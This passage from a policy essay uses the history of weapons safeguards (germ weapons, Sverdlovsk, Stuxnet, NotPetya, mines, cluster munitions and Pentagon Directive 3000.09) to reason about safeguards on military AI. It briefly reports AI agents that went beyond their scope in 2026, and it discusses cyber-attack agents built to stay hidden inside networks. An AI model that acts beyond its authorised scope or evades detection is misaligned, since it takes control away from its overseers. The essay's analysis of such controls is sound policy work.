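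Peurifoy's refusal to sign worked because he knew which parts a safe bomb needed and his colleagues could test those parts in a furnace. An engineer with the same authority over a military AI system could insist on tested barriers but could not certify what goals the system would pursue, as the comparison with SUBSAFE showed.

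## Biological weapons and self-spreading malware: weapons that can harm their owners

Nuclear safeguards guard against accidental or unauthorised detonation. A contagious disease or self-spreading computer program can harm its owner even after an authorised attack hits its target, because it may keep spreading. If fear of harming themselves makes governments careful, that caution should be easiest to see with these weapons.

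Governments have handled weapons that can harm their owners very differently. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them and then expanded its programme. Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, did almost nothing to the other machines it infected. NotPetya, which attackers released in Ukraine in 2017, wrecked computers around the world, including some in Russia, the country that Western governments blame for it.

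### Why the United States gave up germ weapons

By 1969 the US armed forces had stocks of biological agents for killing people, incapacitating them and destroying crops, and the Vietnam War had added to public criticism of the programme. That October, the *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, set out the choices for President Nixon's advisers. It called biological weapons "relatively uncontrollable" because nobody could be confident of confining their effects even within a large target area. It also called them unreliable and concluded that the lethal ones had "no clearly defined military utility".

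Lack of control was only one reason for that conclusion. In an all-out war with the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons would probably have made biological weapons redundant. Biological retaliation would also have been slow, since the United States would have had to detect an attack, launch its own and then wait for people to fall ill. Agents that only incapacitate seemed useful mainly against an unprepared enemy that could not retaliate. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

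The staff's worry about control was also too narrow to support the self-interest argument. The summary covers effects around the target, but not the risk of an American weapon causing an epidemic in America. Nixon did warn of global epidemics when he announced his decision, so this fear was at least part of the public case. But anthrax, one of the main agents in the stockpile, hardly ever spreads from person to person.

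In the same review, the United States renounced the first use of chemical weapons but kept a stockpile to deter others. Nerve agents act quickly and suit a battlefield, and the threat of retaliation could force an enemy, as well as American troops, to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing. Chemical weapons are both more useful than germs and easier to confine, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered more. However, the United States also kept nuclear weapons, whose fallout it could not confine, which suggests that uncontrollable effects were not enough to make it give up a weapon it valued.

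The summary notes that germ weapons are fairly cheap and that almost any industrial nation could make them, but it does not list discouraging other countries from making them among its reasons. Outside the government, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that it was not in a nuclear power's interest to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, reports that Meselson gave his former colleague Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness. His worry about imitation was reasonable. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union later built a small germ bomb that closely resembled one in declassified American documents.

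Giving up the weapons also seemed to require little sacrifice. The *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* point out that the United States could quickly start making offensive agents again if it kept its research base and held its factory in readiness. Restarting would have been slower after the government destroyed its stocks and converted its facilities in the early 1970s. Nixon also benefited politically. He made the announcement at Fort Detrick, the centre of germ-weapons research, and had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

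In the terms of the self-interest argument, the government gave up almost nothing, so *c* was close to zero. A small risk of disaster could therefore have justified the decision, but so could a little favourable press coverage. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* even renamed what was left "The Biological Research Program". Wampler describes how the CIA violated Nixon's order by keeping a small stock, including smallpox virus and 100 grams of anthrax, until a Senate investigation exposed it in 1975.

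### The Soviet Union signs the ban and expands

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, though negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries began signing it in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

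According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its programme at the end of 1971, just before the Biological Weapons Convention was signed. The programme eventually included 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a civilian front organisation. Some of its factories were kept ready for a major war and could together have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested thirteen combinations of agent and delivery system.

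Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating, and American deception gave them some reason to. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year, a few months before the Soviet leadership approved the expansion. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, think the deception may have led to the massive growth of its anthrax work.

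If so, this is a real case of a problem in the race models, where a false report about a rival starts a race. But there is little evidence for this. Leitenberg says that the American messages don't appear in the Central Committee papers researchers have obtained, which date from 1986 to 1992, and that Soviet intelligence never found a site for the supposed American work. American behaviour also can't explain why the programme existed, because the Soviet Union started it in 1928, when no other country had one.

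The Soviet Union also had domestic reasons for its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that Soviet biology had fallen badly behind and that scientists decided to "play the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country and get modern laboratories. The defence ministry's records of the decision to pursue the programme remain secret, so historians can't tell how much weight the leadership gave to American cheating, the scientists' ambitions or any military plan.

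The expected targets make the choice harder to explain as self-protection. The Soviet Union's germ weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the Soviets meant them for Europe. In a European war, Soviet soldiers would have fought close to the places these weapons infected.

### The missing filter at Sverdlovsk

In spring 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* says the machines then ran for several hours, and spores drifted over a ceramics factory and the surrounding district. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) gives a death toll of 68 or more, and some witnesses put it at about 105. The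 KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, so the true number is unknown.

The Soviet government said that people had eaten tainted meat, and it kept foreign investigators out for more than a decade. Its account persuaded some experts. Meselson examined the evidence for the CIA and doubted that a weapons accident had happened, and in 1988 he called the Soviet account completely plausible. He changed his mind after he led a team to the city in 1992 and 1993. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), which he wrote with colleagues, showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the military plant to the city's southern edge. Livestock had died farther along the same line.

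Soviet officials also hid the truth from each other. Boris Yeltsin, who was the local Communist Party chief in 1979, said in 1992 that he was first given an official explanation involving a dog, and that the KGB later admitted the military was responsible. Yeltsin said he then went to Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who phoned the defence minister and told him to scrap the plant. The military moved the work elsewhere instead.

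By 1990 a defector had told Britain about the wider programme, and the Soviet foreign ministry suggested being a little more open about Sverdlovsk. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes how the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said about not having such weapons. The foreign ministry backed down, and that August its minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

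The accident led the Soviet Union to stop making anthrax at Sverdlovsk and build a new plant at Stepnogorsk, an isolated town in Kazakhstan. Wampler and Blanton report that the new plant could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal as the old one. Managers may also have tightened the rules on filters, but the accident did not make the leadership want fewer weapons.

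It had reacted similarly forty years earlier. In 1937 Abram Berlin, the deputy director of an army germ-warfare institute near Moscow, unknowingly infected himself with plague while working on a vaccine. He then travelled to Moscow to report on his progress and infected two other people. All three died. Zilinskas writes that Kremlin officials decided the institute had endangered Moscow and moved it to an island in a lake about 350 kilometres away. The move made Moscow, where the officials lived, safer.

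The Sverdlovsk accident harmed the weapon's owner if the owner is the Soviet state, since the dead were Soviet citizens. The officials who ran the programme lost much less. After the Palomares accident, the Pentagon had to worry about losing access to Spain, but the families in Sverdlovsk had no separate government to complain for them, and for years they did not know what to complain about. Yeltsin promised them pensions in 1992, but they had apparently not received the money by 2001.

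### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and no routine way to check whether a member obeys it. A country that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Leitenberg says the United States and the Soviet Union removed provisions for on-site verification from the British draft, although other historians dispute that the draft contained them.

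Inspection would have been difficult in any case. A laboratory that grows a dangerous germ to test a vaccine has much of the equipment and skill that a weapons laboratory needs. The quantities can be tiny, and the CIA's forbidden 100 grams of anthrax would have fitted in a jam jar. A factory waiting for wartime orders may contain no weapons when an inspector arrives. Even a half-built weapon may have an innocent explanation. A Russian general, Valentin Yevstigneyev, admitted in 1998 that workers at Sverdlovsk had made copies of American germ bombs, but said they did it to learn how to defend against them.

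Even with autopsy samples, wind records and a map of the victims, scientists could not agree on whether the amount of spores released at Sverdlovsk proved that the plant was making weapons. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram had escaped, little enough that the plant might have been doing defensive research. American weapons experts laughed at that figure and thought the release must have been pounds, at least several hundred times as much. Testimony from people who had worked in the programme eventually did more to settle the question than the physical evidence.

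In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring to the treaty. According to Wampler, the Bush administration objected that the measures might not catch cheating, might hamper American work on defence and might expose companies' commercial secrets. The last two concerns would have applied even to a country that obeyed the treaty. Russia had also resisted inspection. In September 1992 it agreed to let foreigners visit its military laboratories, but between 1993 and 1996 its negotiators argued about the terms until the talks collapsed. Its three main military facilities were still closed to foreign visitors when Leitenberg wrote. Rivals would face some of the same difficulties in checking each other's AI safeguards, as a later section discusses.

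### Stuxnet: a worm that checked its target

A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while examining a customer's faulty computers in Iran. Journalists and most researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. It was built to damage centrifuges at Natanz, the plant where Iran enriches uranium, by interfering with the equipment that controls their speed.

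The worm had to spread by itself because Natanz was not connected to the internet, so it was bound to infect unrelated computers. Its designers limited the harm in several ways. The destructive part ran only if the worm found industrial equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. On other machines, it mostly looked for more computers to infect. They also limited how many times it could copy itself from one USB stick and set it to stop spreading in June 2012.

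These limits were much better at preventing damage than at stopping the worm from spreading. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, more than half of them in Iran. The American oil company Chevron found the worm on its network and reported no harm. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, roughly a tenth of those installed. Analysts still disagree about whether this delayed Iran by a year or more, or hardly at all. There is no good estimate of what everyone else spent on cleaning up.

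Richard Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, thought the Stuxnet worm looked as if a team of Washington lawyers had supervised it. This is plausible, because the law of war requires attackers to spare civilian property where they can. But the attackers also had a self-interested reason to make the worm precise, because they wanted it to stay hidden. According to David Sanger of the *New York Times*, they wanted the Iranians to blame broken centrifuges on bad parts or their own incompetence. A worm that also stopped power stations in Germany would have brought investigators within days. A less precise worm could also have done expensive damage in American factories, which used the same brand of control equipment as Natanz.

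Once researchers had published their analyses, anyone could study how Stuxnet worked and build something similar without the target check or the end date. Meselson's worry about imitation applies here too, because a safeguard inside a weapon does not stop others from copying the weapon without it. Stuxnet's limits also held partly because the worm could only follow fixed instructions, unlike the AI agents that went beyond their scope in 2026.

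### NotPetya: a worm that did not stop at the border

On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of a popular Ukrainian accounting program to send out the NotPetya malware. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but victims who paid could not recover their files. It spread automatically through company networks, and it reached other countries because many foreign firms had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of the business. American companies were among the victims, and one of the ways it spread was through a tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and then lost to a group that published it.

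Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser at the time, told the journalist Andy Greenberg that the White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion. That figure is rough, but some individual losses are on record. The shipping company Maersk put its own at up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost several hundred million dollars. In Russia, the worm hit the state-controlled oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz. Rosneft said it had switched to a backup system and kept producing oil.

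In February 2018 the United States, Britain and several allies blamed the Russian military for the worm, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of its intelligence service, the GRU. Russia denies responsibility. Researchers have proposed two main explanations for why the worm spread so far. Craig Williams, a researcher at the network company Cisco, thought the attackers meant it as a warning to any company that did business in Ukraine. The other explanation is that they aimed at Ukraine and either misjudged how far the worm would spread or did not care.

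The security company ESET found that the attackers' backdoor in the accounting software collected the official registration number of each company that used it. The attackers could therefore have identified each network and hit only ministries or banks, but they sent the worm to a large part of the Ukrainian economy at once. This makes an innocent mistake less likely. However, most of the infections that ESET detected were in Ukraine, which fits a national target better than a global one. Neither explanation requires the attackers to have wanted to hit Rosneft, but there was an obvious risk that the worm would reach Russian companies with Ukrainian connections.

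### Why some owners took more care

In the two biological cases, the weapon's expected value seems to explain the governments' decisions better than its danger does. Both governments must have known that germs were dangerous to handle. The American staff thought germ weapons added almost nothing to a nuclear arsenal. Some Soviet generals and scientists expected their programme to be useful, and it continued despite an embarrassing accident and a treaty.

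Usefulness also helps to explain why Stuxnet was more precise than NotPetya. Stuxnet's owners wanted to go on damaging centrifuges for months without anyone noticing, and precision helped them do that. NotPetya destroyed thousands of computers in an afternoon, which was bound to be noticed, so a few thousand more victims did not spoil the operation. The extra victims may even have helped if the aim was to frighten foreign investors.

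Secrecy therefore had opposite effects at Natanz and Sverdlovsk. An attacker who needs to stay hidden during an operation has a reason to avoid accidents that attract attention, while a government that can hide an accident afterwards has less reason to prevent the next one. A military AI programme could well face both incentives, because a cyber unit needs its agent to go undetected inside an enemy network and can also classify the report when the agent breaks something.

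The prospect of being harmed by their own weapons restrained owners less than the self-interest argument suggests. The Kremlin moved dangerous work away from Moscow but accepted it in another Soviet city, and whoever released NotPetya accepted a risk to Russian companies. In both cases the people at risk lived in the country that owned the weapon but had no say over its use. Stuxnet's owners may have wanted to protect American factories, but they had two other good reasons for care, so their caution is weak evidence that the risk to those factories mattered.

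All of these explanations rest on a few famous cases. Those cases leave out any worm precise enough never to be noticed and any reckless one that an official quietly cancelled, so they cannot show how often governments are careful. Accounts of the motives behind both worms are largely guesses based on the code and on anonymous officials. The two superpowers also differed in ways that have little to do with weapons, including whether their citizens could protest. Most importantly, none of these governments gave up a self-spreading weapon that it badly wanted, so the cases cannot show whether fear of harming itself would ever be enough to make a government do so.

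## Sea mines, landmines and cluster munitions: safeguards that protect other people

Unlike a germ or a computer worm, which can travel back to the country that released it, a landmine stays where soldiers left it, and after they leave, the people who step on it are usually civilians. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* (2026) reports that 84 percent of the victims whose status was known were civilians.

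These safeguards mostly protect people other than the government that laid the mines, so self-interest alone gives it little reason to pay for them. Governments have still accepted several, but mostly in peacetime, and it is a harder test whether they keep them when they feel threatened.

### Sea mines and the one-hour rule

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Some drifted away and kept sinking Chinese boats long after the fighting ended. China, which had been neutral, told the 1907 peace conference at The Hague that mines had killed five or six hundred of its people.

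The conference produced the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907), usually called Hague Convention VIII. The text published by the US State Department forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose. Navies gave up little by accepting these rules. A drifting mine is mainly useful for dropping in front of a pursuing ship, which takes less than an hour, and a mine that has broken loose no longer guards anything and may hit its owner's ships.

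Even so, the convention had several loopholes. It banned mines off an enemy's coast only if their sole purpose was to stop merchant ships, and a navy could claim another purpose. Navies had to warn shipping about unguarded minefields only when military needs allowed. A country whose mines didn't meet the standard had to convert them as soon as possible, but there was no deadline. And the rules applied only if every country in the war was a party. Russia never signed, so the convention did not strictly bind anyone in the First World War. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a study of the treaty and of what navies did afterwards, concludes that the convention has never been strictly applicable in any war.

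On 5 August 1914, Britain's first full day at war, a converted German passenger steamer laid mines off the English coast. The British cruiser HMS Amphion sank the steamer, rescued some of its crew, and struck one of its mines the next morning. The explosion killed more than a hundred British sailors and some of the rescued Germans. By the end of the war, the United States and Britain had laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to keep German submarines out of the Atlantic. They announced the danger area, as the convention required, but clearing the mines took much of 1919.

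In the Second World War, new types of mine made the convention's limits even easier to avoid, because the convention covered only mines that explode on contact. In autumn 1939 Germany laid magnetic mines, which respond to a ship's steel hull, in British shipping lanes. One sank the Simon Bolivar, a liner from the neutral Netherlands, and killed scores of people. In 1945 American bombers dropped about 12,000 magnetic, acoustic and pressure mines around Japan. The campaign was called Operation Starvation, so merchant ships were almost certainly among the targets.

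The United States was more careful at Haiphong in North Vietnam in 1972. President Nixon gave foreign ships three daylight periods to leave the harbour before the mines became active, and the mines had timers that later destroyed or disabled them. Many of the ships there were Soviet, and sinking them could have widened the war, whereas the Chinese fishermen of 1905 had no navy that anyone feared. *1907 Hague Convention VIII* credits the treaty with influencing the customary law on sea mines, so the treaty may have had some effect despite its failure in the world wars.

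### How a mine expires

Two mechanisms can limit how long a landmine stays active. A self-destruct mechanism uses a timer to detonate the mine after a fixed period. A self-deactivating mine can no longer fire once an essential part, usually the battery, runs out. It still contains explosive and looks like a live mine, so someone has to clear it.

The 1996 *Amended Protocol II* requires both features in antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. It belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now also discuss autonomous weapons. Its Technical Annex has two limits:

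- No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If an army scatters 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, but no more than ten may still work as mines after four months. If the timer doesn't work in 1,000 mines, the battery has to fail on time in 99% of them.

Armies can lay mines by hand without either feature if they fence, mark and guard the minefield. As with the nuclear arsenal, the safeguard was easier to require in new weapons than in old ones. The protocol let countries delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already made, and the Dutch government's treaty database records a declaration by Belarus under that clause.

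### Leaving the Ottawa treaty

The Ottawa treaty of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, bans all antipersonnel mines, including those with timers. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poland to Weaken Global Treaty by Making Landmines for Eastern Border* (2025) reports that recorded casualties fell from around 25,000 in 1999 to 5,757 in 2023. The ban probably caused some of this decline, though casualties also depend on how many wars are being fought and how much land people have cleared of mines.

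For more than twenty-five years, no member left the Mine Ban Treaty. Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Withdrawal takes six months and isn't possible for a country at war, so a government that fears war has a reason to leave before one starts. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty doesn't allow suspension. It has since used antipersonnel mines, including some dropped from drones.

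Polish politicians argued that Poland would be mined in a war even if it laid no mines itself. In UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*, the member of parliament Joanna Kluzik-Rostkowska says that the only question was whether the mines on Polish soil in a war would be Russian or also Polish. Similarly, in the race models, a government's caution achieves less if its rival will cause much of the danger anyway. It still achieves something, though, because a field mined by two armies takes longer to clear than a field mined by one.

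Kluzik-Rostkowska also said that almost three million Ukrainian mines significantly delayed the Russian advance at the start of the invasion. But Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International says in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu* (2026) that nobody presented data on the mines' effectiveness while Poland was deciding to leave the treaty. Both could be right, because mines may well slow an army down even if nobody has measured by how much. A government that expects an invasion may leave the treaty without waiting for that data.

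Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines. Star's *AB ülkesinden dikkat çeken adım* reports that the state manufacturer Belma could raise its output from about 100,000 a year to 1.2 million. At that rate, making them all would take more than twelve years. Finland finished destroying its stock of over one million mines in 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's records. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that it now wants a million new ones for about that price. Colonel Riku Mikkonen of the Finnish army says Finland will record where it lays them and remove them after a conflict. This procedural safeguard depends on Finland still holding the ground and the records when the war ends.

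These countries expect to mine their own land, so unlike the navies that killed neutral sailors, they would endanger many of their own citizens, who can vote. This makes it harder to explain the withdrawals as indifference to other people. The governments seem to have decided that occupation would be worse than mines. This is the race models' comparison of *L* with *D*, with civilian deaths counted on both sides.

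Norway also borders Russia and has kept the ban, although its border is only about 200 kilometres long, compared with Finland's 1,340. Lebanon joined the treaty during a conflict. Of the 162 remaining members, 157 report having no stockpiled antipersonnel mines. Many of them are unlikely to be invaded, so their restraint is weak evidence of how they would behave under threat. The withdrawals did not cause the rise in casualties since 2023. In 2025 the rise came mainly from new mines in Myanmar and from refugees returning to Syria, neither of which belongs to the treaty.

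### Why the American timer survived

The United States never joined the Ottawa treaty, arguing that it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula. Just Security reports that since 2011 American policy has allowed only antipersonnel mines that self-destruct and self-deactivate. President Obama limited their use to Korea, President Trump lifted that limit in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. The US Department of War's *Review of the Department of War's Policy on Landmines* (December 2025) lifted the limit again and let regional commanders authorise use of the mines. This interim policy applies until the secretary signs a permanent one.

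All four changes kept the timer. The interim policy requires every activated mine, including those that soldiers lay by hand, to self-destruct within 30 days and to have a back-up that deactivates it. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Policy on Landmines* (2020) has the same requirement in almost the same words. Both are stricter than the 1996 protocol, which lets armies lay some mines by hand without timers.

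One reason is that the timer helps the army that lays the mines. The 2020 policy mentions mines that destroy themselves after two hours or forty-eight hours. An army can block a road with them during an enemy counter-attack, then advance along it two days later. A timer would suit a permanent border defence much less well. If Poland or Finland laid a belt of one million mines that expired after 30 days, it would need about twelve million a year to maintain it.

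The timer also made it easier to lift the other limits. In 2020 the White House said that the restrictions could put American forces at a "severe disadvantage". Vic Mercado, a senior Pentagon official, argued that advanced safeguards now allowed the military to use mines responsibly. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their race model, where making a dangerous technology safer can lead a government to use it more. Civilians may still benefit if the safeguard works well enough.

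Pentagon officials told The Washington Times (2020) that the chance of an American antipersonnel mine staying active past its set period was six in a million. American forces scattered about 118,000 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, and congressional auditors later reported that clearance workers had found well over a thousand that had failed to self-destruct in one part of the battlefield in Kuwait. The workers had to treat each one as live, even though many may have had dead batteries. The official figure covers only mines that can still go off, so the discovery doesn't disprove it.

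A timer also doesn't protect people nearby before it runs out. Landmine Monitor researchers think American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). *Understanding Landmines*, from the Quaker lobby group FCNL, notes that such mines can self-destruct hours or days after they land. This safeguard is itself an explosion, and villagers who don't know the timer's setting can't predict when it will happen.

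The 2025 policy did weaken one protection. In 2020 the department was still destroying the old mines without timers in its inactive stocks. It now destroys only mines that are inoperable or unsafe. It still promises not to use mines without timers, but it will keep any working ones it has left.

### Cluster munitions and the 1 percent limit

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small bombs, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some don't explode when they land and can kill people years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which more than a hundred countries have joined, bans nearly all such weapons. The United States didn't join. Instead, its defense secretary, Robert Gates, ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded.

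Suppose a battery fires 1,000 submunitions, which takes about fourteen shells of a common American type. A 1 percent failure rate would leave 10 live duds on the ground, and a 6 percent rate would leave 60. If an army fired 100,000 of these shells over a long war, it would leave about 72,000 duds at 1 percent and 432,000 at 6 percent. A 1 percent limit would therefore prevent five-sixths of the duds, but the rest would still make the land dangerous to farm.

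American commanders had their own reason to want fewer duds. In the 1991 Gulf War, unexploded American submunitions killed more than twenty American service members, some of whom had picked them up. An attacking army has to cross the ground it has just shelled, so its duds endanger its own soldiers. The Pentagon knew this for seventeen years before it set the limit, and it then allowed ten more years to meet it.

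In November 2017, thirteen months before the deadline, Patrick Shanahan, the deputy defense secretary, cancelled the limit on using existing stocks. The Pentagon argued that cluster munitions were legitimate weapons, especially against massed or scattered forces, and that giving them up before it had enough replacements risked failure in battle. It also argued that ordinary shells might do more damage to civilians, because a force would have to fire more of them. Commanders could approve the use of old munitions until better ones arrived, but new purchases had to meet the 1 percent limit or have features that reduced the danger from duds.

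The third argument has some merit. One shell full of submunitions can cover an area that would otherwise take several large explosions, though those explosions leave far fewer duds. But the timing suggests that the lack of replacements mattered most. The Army had already replaced the submunitions in one of its main rockets with a warhead that scatters tungsten fragments and leaves no duds, and it kept that warhead after the limit ended. It had no comparable replacement ready for artillery shells.

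In July 2023 President Biden agreed to send cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary shells. American law bars the export of cluster munitions that leave more than 1 percent of their submunitions unexploded, so he had to waive the ban. The Pentagon said that the shells it chose had failure rates of no more than 2.35 percent, or about 24 duds for every 1,000 submunitions. Ukraine promised in writing not to use the shells in cities and to record where it fired them. The duds would lie on Ukrainian land, but Ukraine's government, like Poland's, accepted a danger to its own people because it feared something worse. Ukrainian and American officials argued that Russian occupation would harm civilians more than the duds would.

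In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, again citing Russia. It had never owned any cluster munitions, so the ban had only taken away the option of acquiring them.

The United States has not used cluster munitions itself since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026), but it reportedly signed a deal worth at least $210 million for a new Israeli-made shell, the XM1208. The Army had been looking for a replacement that would meet the Pentagon's policy on duds. If the shell performs as intended, the safeguard will have come about ten years late, as part of a new weapon. One reason to wait for evidence from the field is the record of Israel's M85 submunition, which has a self-destruct fuse. Its makers claimed a failure rate below 1 percent, but after the 2006 war in Lebanon, the demining charity Norwegian People's Aid and its partners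 estimated that about one in ten had failed.

Finland, by contrast, stayed out of the convention and kept an artillery shell whose 49 submunitions have self-destruct fuses, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. These fuses protect civilians less than a ban would, but a frightened government also has less reason to abandon them.

### What the lasting safeguards cost

The safeguards that governments kept under threat did little to weaken their own forces in combat. A self-destructing mine stops guarding the ground after a while, but an army on the move may want that. The rocket warhead without submunitions does much the same job as the one it replaced. Governments dropped the safeguards that took away a weapon they thought they might need and couldn't replace with anything as good. The amount of harm each safeguard prevented seems to have mattered less. The Ottawa treaty probably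 spared more civilians than the self-destruct timers on American mines, but five of its members left it before anyone had invaded them.

The closest equivalent to the timer for a cyber-attack agent is an expiry date, which Stuxnet already had. A unit that needs an agent for a three-day operation loses almost nothing if the agent shuts down after a week. But someone would have to keep renewing an agent meant to wait inside an enemy's network for years, as with a minefield along a border. A list of civilian networks that the agent must leave alone is more like the Pentagon's 1 percent limit on duds. A government that felt threatened could waive the list as quickly as the Pentagon waived that limit, unless engineers had already found another route to the target.

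## The United States: rules on military AI and the push for speed

The Pentagon could cancel its 1 percent limit on duds with a memo because the limit was its own policy, not a law. Most American safeguards on military AI are also policies rather than laws, and since January 2026 the department's leaders have been telling staff to look for rules they can waive.

### How a drone gets a safeguard, or loses it

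Suppose the Army wants an attack drone that breaks off if it loses sight of its assigned target. Getting that feature into service takes roughly these steps:

1. Officers write it into the requirement for the drone.
2. Contracting staff make it a term that the manufacturer has to meet, and pay for it.
3. Engineers test the feature, and then soldiers try out the drone in realistic conditions.
4. Lawyers check that the weapon is lawful, and senior officials review it if it is autonomous enough.
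5. Commanders field the drone and decide whether crews may switch the feature off.

An official can waive some of these steps for the drone, but the feature can also be left out without a waiver. If nobody thinks of it when writing the requirement, the manufacturer is unlikely to add it for free. A program can cut tests to meet its schedule, as the Osprey program did, and crews can leave a weapon in automatic mode, as Patriot crews did.

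### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012. The latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

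Under the directive, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that the right level depends on the situation, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A person therefore doesn't have to approve each shot. An officer who sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley within the next hour may have exercised enough judgment, even though the drone picks the tanks. A Pentagon official told Breaking Defense that the directive doesn't prohibit any particular weapon.

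Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for policy take part in both reviews. The under secretary in charge of research joins them for the first, and the under secretary in charge of purchasing joins them for the second. One exception covers supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against sudden attacks. A Patriot battery guarding a base would probably qualify, even though Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

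The directive also requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon should finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or request instructions. Engineers have to test the weapon again if they change its software or if machine learning changes how it operates. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review but not the legal review.

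The directive does not cover cyber weapons or software that only recommends targets, so it would not require senior review of the cyber-attack agent in the earlier examples. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right.

The Pentagon has adopted safeguards as a stated policy with a review procedure. The reviews may well have led to safeguards in weapons, but the Pentagon doesn't publish a list of the systems it has reviewed, so outsiders can't tell how often reviewers insisted on a change. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in the policy's 2023 revision, which added a flowchart and a working group to help programmes through the process.

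President Trump ordered another revision of the directive on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, and told it to review the directive every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. By early December there was no public sign of a new text, so the 2023 version appears to remain in force.

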